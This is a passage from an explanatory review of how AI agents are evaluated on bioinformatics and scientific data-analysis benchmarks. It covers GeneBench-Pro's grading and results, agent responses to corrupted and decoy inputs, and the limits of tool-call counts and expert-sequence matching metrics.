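Using only the tested partners narrowly misses the accepted partner frequency, by 0.0048, or 1.6 times the tolerance. The reference analysis also has a weakness, because one of the 16 groups has 130 of the 500 partners but only 6 completed tests. One more positive result among those six would raise the overall partner frequency by at least 0.04, about 14 times the tolerance. A cautious statistician might therefore combine this group with similar ones, or use a model that supplements scarce data with data from the other groups. Such a model is not among OpenAI's 29 alternatives and would probably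 give a number outside the tolerance, so the grader would fail a defensible analysis.

### What the outside reviewers caught

Eleven experts outside OpenAI, from graduate students to professors, reviewed 84 candidate problems. OpenAI withdrew two for fatal flaws and kept the other 82, so 47 of the final 129 problems had no outside review.

Some reviewers found errors in the reference solutions. One problem asked for a genetic correlation using LD score regression, a standard method that requires a weighted regression, but the reference program used an ordinary one. In another problem, a faulty formula in the simulation made the correlation between parents' and children's genetic scores too low, at 0.38. The builders corrected both errors.

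Others found prompts that omitted essential information. A cancer problem asked whether a gene was active. The private solution counted only activation caused by a DNA rearrangement, but the agent's materials did not make this clear, so an agent could reasonably have counted extra copies of the gene as activation. The builders added the missing condition. In a problem about mixed ancestry, the grader would have rejected a defensible way to handle uncertain stretches of DNA. A reviewer pointed this out, and the builders changed the grader to accept that method.

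Simulation prevents some disputes over reference answers, but people still write the prompt and the reference program, and they can make the same kinds of mistakes as with real data. The 47 unreviewed problems may contain more of these mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.1% on the unreviewed problems and 25.7% on the reviewed ones, which is some evidence that not many of the unreviewed ones are unanswerable. But the difference is within the margin of error, and the reviewed problems may be harder because OpenAI also asked reviewers for ways to make problems harder.

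The reviewers could see each problem's design and solution, which helps them find errors but doesn't show that an expert with only the prompt and the files would reach the same answer. Li and Ho report no human pass rate, probably because they estimate that a typical problem would take an expert 10 to 40 hours.

### Results

Each model made ten attempts at each problem, except the Claude Opus and GPT Pro models, which made five. These are some of the scores at each model's best reported setting:

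| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 24.3–38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 22.5–35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 11.0–21.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 8.2–16.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 5.1–11.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.6% | 2.6–7.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 3.7% with reasoning turned off to 28.7% at the maximum reasoning setting. The problems are harder than those in the first GeneBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 25.0%.

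GPT-6 Astra has since reached 37.8%, according to the software company Vellum. In June, OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) said that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's score is well short of saturation, although later models may have done better. Scores from Artificial Analysis will not be directly comparable, because OpenAI gave it a separate set of 50 relatively difficult problems, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.3%.

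OpenAI's models rank highest on a benchmark that OpenAI built. OpenAI used GPT models to find weaknesses in the draft problems and make them harder, and suspected that this would put GPT models at a disadvantage because the builders would keep revising a problem until those models failed. The rankings show no sign of this disadvantage. Li and Ho used AI systems to help design and review the problems. If those were GPT models, some reference analyses may reflect choices that GPT models tend to make, which could bias the results in their favor.

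### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Li and Ho read the explanations that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave in selected runs. They concluded that both models usually notice the relevant clue, but the stronger one is better at changing its analysis in response, a difference they call the gap between noticing and acting. The weaker model tends to treat a warning sign as a minor data-cleaning problem when it should change the statistical method.

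In one problem, the agent must estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein in the blood. The laboratory measures six fragments of the protein, and two of them give misleading readings that depend on the person's genes. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both removed four faulty calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol compared how each fragment's reading changed with the number of copies of the variant, saw that two disagreed with the rest, and averaged the other four.

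Another problem is to estimate how well a drug works when patients start taking it at different times. GPT-5.5 accounted for the different starting times and for a 90-day delay before the drug takes effect. It did not account for how a patient's test results affect when treatment begins and how treatment then changes later results. GPT-5.6 Sol used a method designed for this situation, which weights patients based on how likely they were to start treatment.

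The explanations fit Li and Ho's account, but they also fit a simpler one, that GPT-5.5 may never have noticed the problem that ruined its answer. In both cases, it dealt with the problem it mentioned and did not mention the other. The models wrote these explanations as short summaries for their final answers, so they could also have left out problems they did notice. Li and Ho don't count how often each kind of failure occurred. Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers quoted in OpenAI's announcement, had a different impression, that most of the agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data because they "aren't cautious enough".

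An agent that never looks for problems needs more checks, but one that looks and carries on regardless of what it finds needs a better way to revise its plan.

### One wrong step, no credit

GeneBench-Pro gives a run full credit if every required number is within its tolerance, and no credit otherwise. Li and Ho defend this rule by arguing that an agent has not automated an analysis if it completes several steps correctly but gets the wrong answer to the question that a decision depends on. For example, an agent that identified the deletions correctly but got the couple's risk wrong would not help a couple considering the DRX1 result.

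They concede that the rule discards useful information, because a run that makes one mistake at the last decision point gets the same score as one that fails immediately. In the DRX1 problem, an agent that used only the tested partners would get four of the five numbers right but still score zero, the same as an agent that took the raw measurements at face value and got none right.

The rule also makes small differences in skill look large. An agent that gets each of $n$ independent decisions right with probability $r$ has a pass rate of $r^n$. With the median of six decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate of 28.7% corresponds to getting 81% of decisions right, and Claude Opus 4.8's 16.0% corresponds to 74%. These figures are only illustrative, because decisions differ in difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on 45.7% of the problems and passed at least half its attempts on another 30.2%,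 so its failures are concentrated in certain problems.

Partial credit can reward a result that is right by accident. The DRX1 analysis that required too much evidence for a deletion would earn two marks out of five, one of them for a risk to the child that was correct only because two errors cancelled out. Li and Ho may add scores for individual stages in future versions, but they intend to keep the all-or-nothing pass rate as the main result. That seems right, because the pass rate shows whether the agent can be trusted with the whole task, while stage scores would help explain why it can't.

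Even a perfect score would leave some parts of research untested. Li and Ho acknowledge that the simulated files don't reproduce the missing documentation, scale and peculiarities of real studies. The builders also place the clues so that a careful analyst can find them. In the DRX1 data, real deletions and false signals are far apart on the relevant score, but they might overlap in data from a real laboratory. And because every problem has an answer, an agent never gets credit for saying that the data are too poor to give one.

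### Corrupted files, decoys and long prompts

Another way to test agents is to take a task they can already do and alter the inputs. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) did this with ten common bioinformatics tasks, such as finding the mutation behind a case of cystic fibrosis or identifying viruses in a sample from a sick dolphin. Most of the data are real.

On the unaltered tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%. A language model judged whether the agent had produced the expected files at each stage, under instructions to prioritize completion over correct results. These figures are not comparable with pass rates on GeneBench-Pro.

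The researchers then made three kinds of change and read the traces to see how an agent responded. They don't name the agent for this part, but it was probably GPT-5.2 running in OpenAI's Codex, which they used for their repeated runs.

When the researchers corrupted the input files, the agent noticed in seven of the ten tasks, and the type of corruption seems to have made a large difference. In six tasks, they replaced about 90% of the letters in the DNA or RNA sequences with N, which stands for an unknown base, and set every quality score to the minimum. The agent noticed the corruption in all six. In the other four, the files still looked normal to software, and the agent noticed only one, a table of gene counts in which every entry was 777. It missed a results table filled with constant values, scrambled information about family members, and 1,600 extra letters scattered through bacterial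 genomes. A person could easily miss the extra letters too, since a bacterial genome has millions, but an analyst who looked at the other two files should have seen the problem.

In four of the seven tasks, the agent reported the corruption but carried on, in some cases by trying another analysis or downloading a replacement file. This is clearer evidence of a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it than the explanations from GeneBench-Pro, because the traces contain both the warning and the later steps. In the gene-count task with the repeated 777s, the agent identified the problem and stopped, as the researchers wanted.

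The decoy test added a plausible but irrelevant file to each task. The agent ignored the decoy in eight tasks and used it in two. In one, it loaded every file whose name had a certain ending, including the genome of an unrelated bacterium. In the other, it used a database of viruses to classify bacteria. A grader that only checked for a results table might have accepted both runs.

For the third test, the researchers put between 808 and 1,877 words of background before the instructions. The text was on the right subject but did not help with the task. Completion fell by 28 percentage points on average, but it fell by 100 points on three tasks, did not change on three others, and rose by 75 points on one. In the three worst cases, the agent kept restating the task and stopped before doing any substantial work.

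Fa and colleagues ran each altered task only once, so the 28-point average is very uncertain. A 75-point rise from adding useless text is hard to explain except as variation between runs, and some of the large falls could have the same cause. The corruption results are easier to interpret because the researchers read what the agent did in each case. But ten runs of one agent can only show that a failure happens, not how common it is.

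The tasks also leave out much of what makes real bioinformatics slow. Each must finish within four hours on a computer with 48 gigabytes of memory, which favours small organisms and tidy inputs. The researchers supply the reference files, whereas analysts usually have to find them and decide which to trust.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) tests separately whether agents can identify a fault and whether they can correct its effects. It gives agents simulated organisms with 20 genes that switch each other on and off, three external signals, and three measurable traits. One gene is stuck at high or low activity, or one signal is always on, and this pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The agent can change genes and signals and observe the traits, with a budget of 31 experiments.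 It must then commit to a diagnosis of the fault before it can test a rescue, an intervention to bring the traits back to normal.

The names of the genes and traits are invented, so the agent can't recall the answer. The researchers tested seven models on 60 organisms, for a total of 420 sessions. On the 20 organisms of medium difficulty, every model did better at rescue than at diagnosis:

| Agent | Rescue | Diagnosis |
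|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |
| Simple program, no language model | 70% | 10% |

An agent can rescue an organism without repairing the fault by changing a different gene further along the chain. Rescue is also an easier task, because several interventions may work but only one of 43 possible diagnoses is correct. The simple program, which blocks each gene in turn and adds up the effects, rescued 70% of the organisms, a higher share than three of the language models managed. The gap in the table therefore shows that a successful rescue is poor evidence of a correct diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the agents reasoned badly.

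Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every fault and every experiment, which let them investigate why diagnoses failed. In 7 of the 60 organisms, no available experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, so even a perfect agent might have failed. The agent could have identified the fault in the other 53. Running more experiments did not help much. Sessions with more experiments than usual for their model had a diagnosis rate of 26%, compared with 29% for the rest.

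The agents also usually had some relevant evidence. On organisms with a rival fault that an experiment could rule out, they ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions before committing to a diagnosis, but they got only 30% of those diagnoses right. The evidence was less complete than the 91% figure suggests, because some organisms had several rival faults. In 15 of the 39 organisms where experiments could rule out every rival, no single experiment could rule them all out.

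The researchers then gave all seven models the same 43 records of past experiments, almost all from sessions by Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the amount of help. When the models saw two candidate faults and the result each predicted for every experiment, they chose the correct fault 88% to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, accuracy fell to 51% to 74%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models could find and interpret the decisive result, but they had trouble working out what each fault would have caused.

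That conclusion is plausible, though one result does not fit it well. When the researchers also removed the two candidates and asked the models to name the fault, most did worse. But Qwen 3.5 improved from 53% to 77%, even though it now had to choose among all the possible faults. The researchers also limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a network of 20 genes. All seven models are older than those that led Terminal-Bench-Science in September, so newer ones may do better.

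Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty part diagnosed the fault correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. Opposite changes may make a fault easier to recognise, or agents may test a gene more thoroughly once they already suspect it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The simulated organisms are much simpler than real ones. Each has a single fault, and the agent can test any gene it likes. Invented names prevent recall, but they also remove the background knowledge a biologist would use to judge which explanations are likely. The researchers therefore warn against applying the failure rates to real biology.

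One session shows how a successful rescue can hide a wrong diagnosis. The agent suspected the gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fit the true fault better than a fault in G008, although none was decisive. The agent ran more experiments and then named G008 anyway. In a later experiment, one trait came out at 0.60, whereas a fault in G008 should have given 0.79. By then the agent could no longer change its diagnosis, but its rescue still worked.

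## Counting tool calls and distinct tools

An evaluator may have thousands of traces, which take a long time to read, but a program can count the tool calls in all of them within minutes. Evaluators use these counts to estimate how much an agent did, how varied its work was and how much of it was wasted. The counts are weak evidence of whether the analysis was valid, and comparing them across tasks or set-ups often leads to wrong conclusions.

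### Five statistics on the gene example

In the invented gene example, the agent made eight calls:

load, summarise, normalise, test, test, adjust, plot, adjust

The expert's solution calls each of five tools once. Let $n_f$ be the number of times the agent calls tool $f$, and $L$ the number of calls in the expert's solution.

| Statistic | Formula | Value here | What evaluators use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
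| Total calls | $N = \sum_f n_f$ | 8 | Effort |
| Distinct tools | number of tools with $n_f \ge 1$ | 6 | Breadth |
| Calls relative to the expert's number | $N / L$ | 8 / 5 = 1.6 | Efficiency |
| Share of calls that succeed | calls that ran without an error, divided by $N$ | 7/8 or 8/8 | Skill in operating the tools |
| Entropy of tool use | $H = -\sum_f p_f \log_2 p_f$, with $p_f = n_f / N$ | 2.5 bits | Repetition or variety |

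Entropy measures how evenly the calls are spread over the tools. Four tools each have one-eighth of the calls and contribute 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits. The other two, *test* and *adjust*, each have a quarter and contribute 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 2.5 bits over all six tools. Entropy is zero if every call goes to the same tool, and with six tools it can't exceed $\log_2 6$ ≈ 2.58 bits. Since $2^{2.5}$ ≈ 5.7, these calls are about as varied as if the agent had used 5.7 tools equally often.

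The number of distinct tools gives a rarely used tool the same weight as one the agent uses constantly. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) describes 1,170 synthetic traces in which agents search the literature and develop research ideas. The traces contain 122,154 calls to seven tools, but 51% of the calls open a file and only 0.5% use the least used tool. The entropy of the calls across tools is about 1.9 bits, compared with 2.8 if the agents had used all seven equally.

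None of the five statistics depends on which tools the agent chose. If the gene run had used the missing *quality_check* instead of *plot*, it would still have 8 calls, 6 distinct tools, a ratio of 1.6 and an entropy of 2.5 bits. Reversing the order of the steps wouldn't change the statistics either.

The share of successful calls can be higher for the worse run, because a call counts as successful whenever the software runs without an error. An agent that repeated *test* to fix a misspelt column name would score 7/8, while one that tried two statistical models and kept the more favourable result would score 8/8.

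For these reasons, *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) treats entropy as a description of a run, not a quality score. Low entropy can come from focus or rigidity, and high entropy from useful exploration or indecision. Arigbabu suggests looking for changes and reading the traces when, for example, an agent normally uses one tool for a certain kind of task and its entropy suddenly rises.

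### Short runs, long runs and varied runs

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, tested 19 models on 259 problems in physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences. GPT-5 averaged 3.41 tool calls per problem and solved 41.3% of the problems, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls and solved 23.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to weaker models repeating similar calls in loops without gaining new information. Their analysis of 6,617 errors supports this explanation, since the median model changed its next action after only 33% of errors.

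The number of calls is still a poor guide to success. Its correlation with success was −0.18, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation. A low count can also have more than one explanation. GPT-5 solved 32.3% of the problems with its tools switched off, so some of its short runs may be on problems it could solve without them. On a task that requires analysing raw files, a very short run might mean that the agent barely looked at the data.

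Shen and colleagues also combine success and efficiency in one score, success weighted by path length. For $M$ tasks it is

$\mathrm{SPL} = \dfrac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i \, \dfrac{L_i}{\max(P_i, L_i)}$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ and 0 otherwise, $L_i$ is the length of the expert's solution, and $P_i$ is the length of the agent's. The gene run would score 5/8 = 0.625. An agent that called only *load*, *normalise* and *test* and still landed within the tolerance would score 1, because the formula has no penalty for being shorter than the expert. It does penalise every extra step, so a sensible additional check costs as much as a pointless repeat.

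Models with similar combined scores can also differ widely in success. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 0.26, although it solved only 32.0% of the problems. GPT-5 scored 0.24. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a longer path may be a valid alternative, and that the score measures agreement with one expert's strategy.

The number of distinct tools an agent uses is just as hard to interpret. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 67 diagnostic tools for developing machine-learning models. The tools inspect data, check code and examine the results of training runs. The researchers trained one model in two ways. Trained with rewards only for final success, it averaged nine calls across two distinct diagnostic tools. Trained with additional rewards for calls that fitted a known solution, it averaged 11 calls across eight distinct tools.

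Yu and colleagues note that these counts don't establish whether the repeated calls were useful, so they tested this separately by hiding the diagnostic results from the agent. Success fell by 14.8 percentage points for the version with eight tools and by 1.6 points for the version with two. Rewording the results instead lowered success by less than one point in either version. The eight-tool agent was therefore using what its tools returned, which is much better evidence of usefulness than the count of eight tools.

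Access to more tools did not help untrained models. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 64.8% of runs without the diagnostic tools and 62.4% with them, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate fell from 65.2% to 61.2%.

### What counts as one call

Two evaluators can get different totals from the same trace, often because they count retries differently. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in code, counts failed calls and calls with no recorded result. If the first *test* in the gene run had stopped with an error, an evaluator who leaves out failures would count seven calls instead of eight, and the ratio to the expert's number would be 1.4 instead of 1.6. Either rule is reasonable, but totals counted under different rules are not comparable.

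The scaffold may also retry calls on its own. In *RETOOL-VIDEO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold for video-analysis agents can repair a request's inputs, substitute another tool or split one request into several calls. The number of requests then reflects the model's decisions, while the number of executed calls reflects the work the computer did.

Many models can put several calls in one message, and the scaffold may run them in parallel. In Guo's collection, messages with any calls contain 3.27 on average and up to 13, so counting those messages instead of the calls would give 37,361 rather than 122,154. Tao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, use the term "tool round" for the set of calls in one message. The distinction affects how to interpret a count, because an agent can react to each result if it makes eight calls one at a time, but not if it makes them all in one message.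 Shen and colleagues avoided the problem by switching parallel calls off.

Reused identifiers and missing tool names can also distort the counts. *CheckerBench* counts each call once by its identifier within a session, which works if no two calls share an identifier. But Guo found reused identifiers in 723 of the 1,170 traces, with one identifier appearing 36 times. Counting each identifier once per trace would miss 8,464 calls, or about 7%. It could also match results to the wrong calls and distort the success rate for each tool. Another 11 calls had no tool name, and a program that doesn't check for missing names would report them as an eighth tool.

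Limits on run length affect both the counts and the scores. Tao and colleagues list published results for a search agent limited to either 30 or 100 turns, where a turn is one message from the model with any calls it contains. The longer limit raised accuracy from 22.3% to 30.1% on one benchmark, but only from 71.0% to 72.3% on another. A run that reaches the limit would have continued, so its recorded length is a minimum. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents are built, notes that a short run can result from an efficient search, a rule in the scaffold that stops the agent early or a low step limit, and that the cause cannot be identified from the count alone.

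Tool-use counts also depend on which tools the agent is offered. Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACER* that these counts reflect an agent's choices only if every tool is available at every step. Their system selects a few likely tools for the agent, for example 5 out of 128, so a narrow range of tools in a trace could reflect that selection instead of the agent's preference.

Counts are least informative for agents that write code. If the agent in the gene example had put the whole analysis in one script, the trace would contain 1 call to 1 distinct tool, with a ratio of 0.2 and an entropy of zero. Splitting the same analysis into eight short scripts would produce 8 calls, but still 1 distinct tool and an entropy of zero.

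Evaluators can partly solve this by classifying what each piece of code does. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) uses text-matching rules to sort coding agents' steps into 13 types, based on both the command and its result. For example, the rules distinguish an edit that worked from one that caused a syntax error. Evaluators could use similar rules to search an analysis script for functions that normalise data or adjust p-values. The rules would need to exclude functions that the script defines but never runs, and detect normalisation code that the agent wrote itself without using a recognisable function.

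### Similar accuracy from different tools

The Galaxy project's comparison, *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy*, shows that the choice of tools may have little effect on accuracy. Galaxy is an online platform with thousands of programs for analysing biological data. Qiu, Lyra and Goecks (2026) had four models attempt 160 bioinformatics tasks, either through Galaxy or by writing their own code. Each model attempted each task three times with each method, for a total of 3,840 runs.

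| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy with Galaxy | Accuracy with custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

The differences on the two larger benchmarks are negligible. The gap on WorkflowBench is 3.6 points, but that is only about four of the 120 runs with each method. The Galaxy project also built the benchmark's ten tasks from its own collection of workflows.

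The two methods can produce very different counts of distinct tools despite nearly equal accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also found that agents often used different Galaxy tools for the same analysis and obtained the same results.

The methods partly overlap, because Galaxy lets agents write small tools of their own, which they did in roughly 30–40% of tasks. The averages could also be similar even if one method works much better than the other on some tasks. Still, the results give no reason to treat a larger or more varied set of tools as a sign of a better analysis.

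A larger study of coding agents shows the same pattern. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examined 143,209 runs and found that agents with nearly equal success can work in consistently different ways. The model, the scaffold and the effort setting all affected what the agents did. Counts can therefore help describe how an agent works even where they don't predict its success.

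### Why long runs seem to fail

Agents do worse on tasks that need more steps. Shen and colleagues grouped their problems by the length of the expert's solution. The average success rate was 47.4% for problems with up to three steps, 28.0% for four to seven steps and 16.4% for eight or more. GPT-5's rate fell from 58.8% in the group with the shortest solutions to 34.6% in the group with the longest.

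This can happen even if later steps are no harder, because the risk of error accumulates over the steps, as it does over the decision points in GeneBench-Pro. If an agent had a 78% chance of getting each step right, its success rate would be about 47% over three steps and 14% over eight, the latter close to the observed 16.4%. The match is only approximate because the groups contain problems of various lengths.

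Hard tasks tend to need more steps, so they produce longer runs. If an evaluator pools runs from easy and hard tasks, most of the long runs and most of the failures will come from the hard tasks. Length will then appear to predict failure even if long and short runs of the same task succeed equally often.

Studies of coding agents show that comparing the average lengths of failed and successful runs can be misleading. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer on average. But when they compared agents on the same task, those that solved it took more steps on average (44.0) than those that did not (39.6).

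That second comparison removes the effect of task difficulty but introduces differences between agents. Stronger agents may take more steps, for example because they test their work more. To find out whether length itself is informative, researchers have to compare repeated runs of the same task by the same agent.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, October 2026) studies programs that observe a run and predict whether it will fail. The usual measure of their performance is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

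One of their examples has two coding tasks with ten runs each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second only once. Suppose a program ignores the runs themselves and scores each one by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the program ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair incorrectly. The other 18 pairs are ties between runs of the same task, and each counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the program cannot distinguish any failed run from a successful run of the same task.

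Real benchmarks have many more tasks, so pairs from the same task are much rarer. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task, the pooled AUROC is

$A_{pool} = w A_{within} + (1 - w) A_{cross}$

In the study's data, $w$ was at most 0.07%. The pooled value therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks or agents.

The main data came from three collections of repeated runs: SWE-agent and SWE-rebench, which consist of coding tasks, and LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains. The researchers compared predictions based only on past failure rates with predictions based on the early part of the run. The early-run predictions used features such as the number of turns, message length, signs of errors, repetition and the variety of tools.

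| Data | Runs | Basis of the prediction | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within the same task and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | Past failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| SWE-agent | 77,951 | First five turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | Early part of the run | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

The researchers also tested measures of length alone on another set of coding runs, in which each model attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. After one to ten turns, these measures predicted failure quite well in the pooled data but scored only 0.502–0.503 within tasks.

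These predictions were made early in a run, but someone evaluating a finished analysis has the whole trace. With complete runs, the within-task AUROC rose to 0.587 on LiveClawBench and 0.656 on the coding tasks with ten attempts each. At 0.656, the program would pick out the failed run in about two out of three pairs. That might help an evaluator decide what to read first, but it is far too unreliable for judging a run.

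Counts may also become less useful as agents improve. Among the 17 models in LiveClawBench, failures were easiest to predict for the weakest model, with a within-task AUROC of 0.832. For the two strongest, the AUROC was 0.444 and 0.490, no better than chance. Weak agents may fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a broken call, whereas a strong agent's failed run can look much like its successful ones.

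The evidence comes mostly from coding. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked part of it on 10,832 runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that task difficulty alone could again produce a pooled AUROC above 0.94. This confirms that pooling is a problem outside coding, but the check didn't measure how well length predicts failure there.

The arithmetic of pooling applies to any benchmark whose tasks differ in difficulty, including scientific ones. Within a task, however, the relationship between run length and correctness could be different in data analysis. An agent that skips a quality check has a shorter run and may get a wrong answer as a result, so shorter runs could be more likely to be wrong. All of these studies predict whether the benchmark will accept the answer, so even a perfect prediction would not identify an accepted answer that came from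 an invalid analysis.

### Fair comparisons of counts

A fair comparison of tool use looks at runs of the same task, with the same tools and limits, and reports successful and failed runs separately. The task must be the same because different tasks need different amounts of work. In *SciDataSailor* (2026), a benchmark for exploring scientific data, agents need few calls to answer a short question and more to report on the structure and quality of a whole data set. An average over both kinds of task mainly reflects how many of each the benchmark has.

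Using the same tools includes using the same scaffold and counting retries and parallel calls by the same rule. A comparison of scaffolds has to use the same model throughout. *Inside the Scaffold* criticises earlier studies for giving different agents different models, which makes it impossible to attribute a difference in behaviour to the scaffold. Evaluators should also report how many runs reached a limit on steps, time or money.

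Successes and failures need separate averages because an agent's overall average number of calls also depends on how often it fails. Suppose two agents each attempt a task ten times, and both make 10 calls when they succeed and 20 when they fail. One succeeds eight times and averages 12 calls, and the other succeeds four times and averages 16. The second agent fails more often, which alone makes it appear less efficient.

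Under these conditions, an unusual count is a good reason to read a run's trace. If nine runs of the gene task make between 5 and 9 calls to the same set of tools, and a tenth reaches an accepted answer after only 2 calls, someone should check the tenth run's trace to find out where the answer came from.

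## Comparing a run with an expert's sequence of tools

Comparing the agent's run with the reference sequence reveals that it skipped the quality check in the gene example, which a count of tool calls doesn't show. The comparison measures agreement with one expert, and an agent can depart from that expert's sequence for good or bad reasons.

### How the measures work

The expert in the gene example used five tools:

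load, quality_check, normalise, test, adjust

The agent's calls were:

load, summarise, normalise, test, test, adjust, plot, adjust

Feng and colleagues built the Earth-Bench tasks to test Earth-Agent. The benchmark uses four measures of agreement between the agent's sequence of tools, $A$, and the expert's sequence, $E$, which has length $m$.

Any-order match is the share of the expert's distinct tools that the agent used at least once:

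$\dfrac{|\mathrm{set}(A) \cap \mathrm{set}(E)|}{|\mathrm{set}(E)|}$

The agent used every tool except *quality_check*, so it scores 4/5.

In-order match also requires the tools to appear in the expert's order. The usual version finds the longest list of tools that appears in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by $m$. Here that list is load, normalise, test, adjust, so the agent again scores 4/5.

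Exact match counts the calls that agree with the expert's sequence before the first difference and divides that count by $m$. The second call differs (*summarise* instead of *quality_check*), so the score is 1/5.

Parameter accuracy follows the same rule but also requires the inputs of each call to be identical. The agent scores 1/5 if it loaded the file with the same settings as the expert, and 0 otherwise. Many Earth-Bench tools take the name of the output file as an input, so under the published formula, an agent that saved the same result under a different name would lose the match.

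An evaluator could also define exact match position by position. The first, third and fourth calls agree with the expert's, which gives 3/5. That score depends on *summarise* happening to be in the position of the missing check. Without *summarise* and the repeated *test*, the later calls would move forward and the score would drop to 1/5, although the analysis would be no worse.

Extra calls don't lower the any-order or in-order score. An agent that called every available tool would get a perfect any-order match, so evaluators need to report the number of calls alongside the score.

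### One name, different formulas

Papers use the same names for different calculations. *Bridging Perception and Action* (Xu, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on Earth-Bench tasks and reports "Tools In Order" using the version with gaps, which gives the gene run 4/5. Feng and colleagues use the same name, but their formula finds the largest $k$ for which the expert's first $k$ tools all appear in the run in the right order. The gene run has no *quality_check*, the expert's second tool, so it scores 1/5.

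The published Earth-Bench scores appear to follow this stricter rule. On tasks that use ordinary colour images, LLaMA-4 used 27.2% of the expert's tools but had an in-order match of 0.5%. The expert solutions to these tasks average 5.8 steps, so if gaps were allowed, any run that used one of the expert's tools would score about a sixth, and the average would be roughly 5% or more.

*EO-Gym* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), another test of agents that analyse satellite images, has a measure called "Tool-any". A run scores 1 if it used all the reference tools, in any order, and 0 if it missed any, so the gene run scores 0 instead of 4/5. A reader who compared this score with an any-order match from Earth-Bench would conclude that the *EO-Gym* agents were much worse at choosing tools.

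### Earth-Bench

For each of the 248 tasks in Earth-Bench, the builders wrote a Python program that solves the task with some of the 104 available tools. The calls in that program became the reference sequence, with an average of 5.4 steps. Feng and colleagues then tested 13 models, all of them now well behind the leading ones. These are the results for six:

| Model | Accuracy | Calls relative to the expert's number | Any-order match | Exact match | Parameter accuracy |
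|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 2.36 | 68.7% | 45.0% | 26.1% |
| Seed-1.6 | 52.5% | 1.31 | 55.4% | 28.4% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.4% | 2.61 | 78.3% | 48.5% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA-4 | 44.9% | 0.29 | 16.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 2.12 | 65.7% | 46.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.7% | 2.73 | 39.8% | 9.5% | 8.2% |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the expert more closely on every measure of agreement. The accuracy gap is about 36 tasks, too large to attribute to chance. The gap remained when Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw*, reran the original agent on 234 of the tasks. GPT-5 answered 65.7% correctly with an any-order match of 67.4%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 49.4% correctly with a match of 77.3%.

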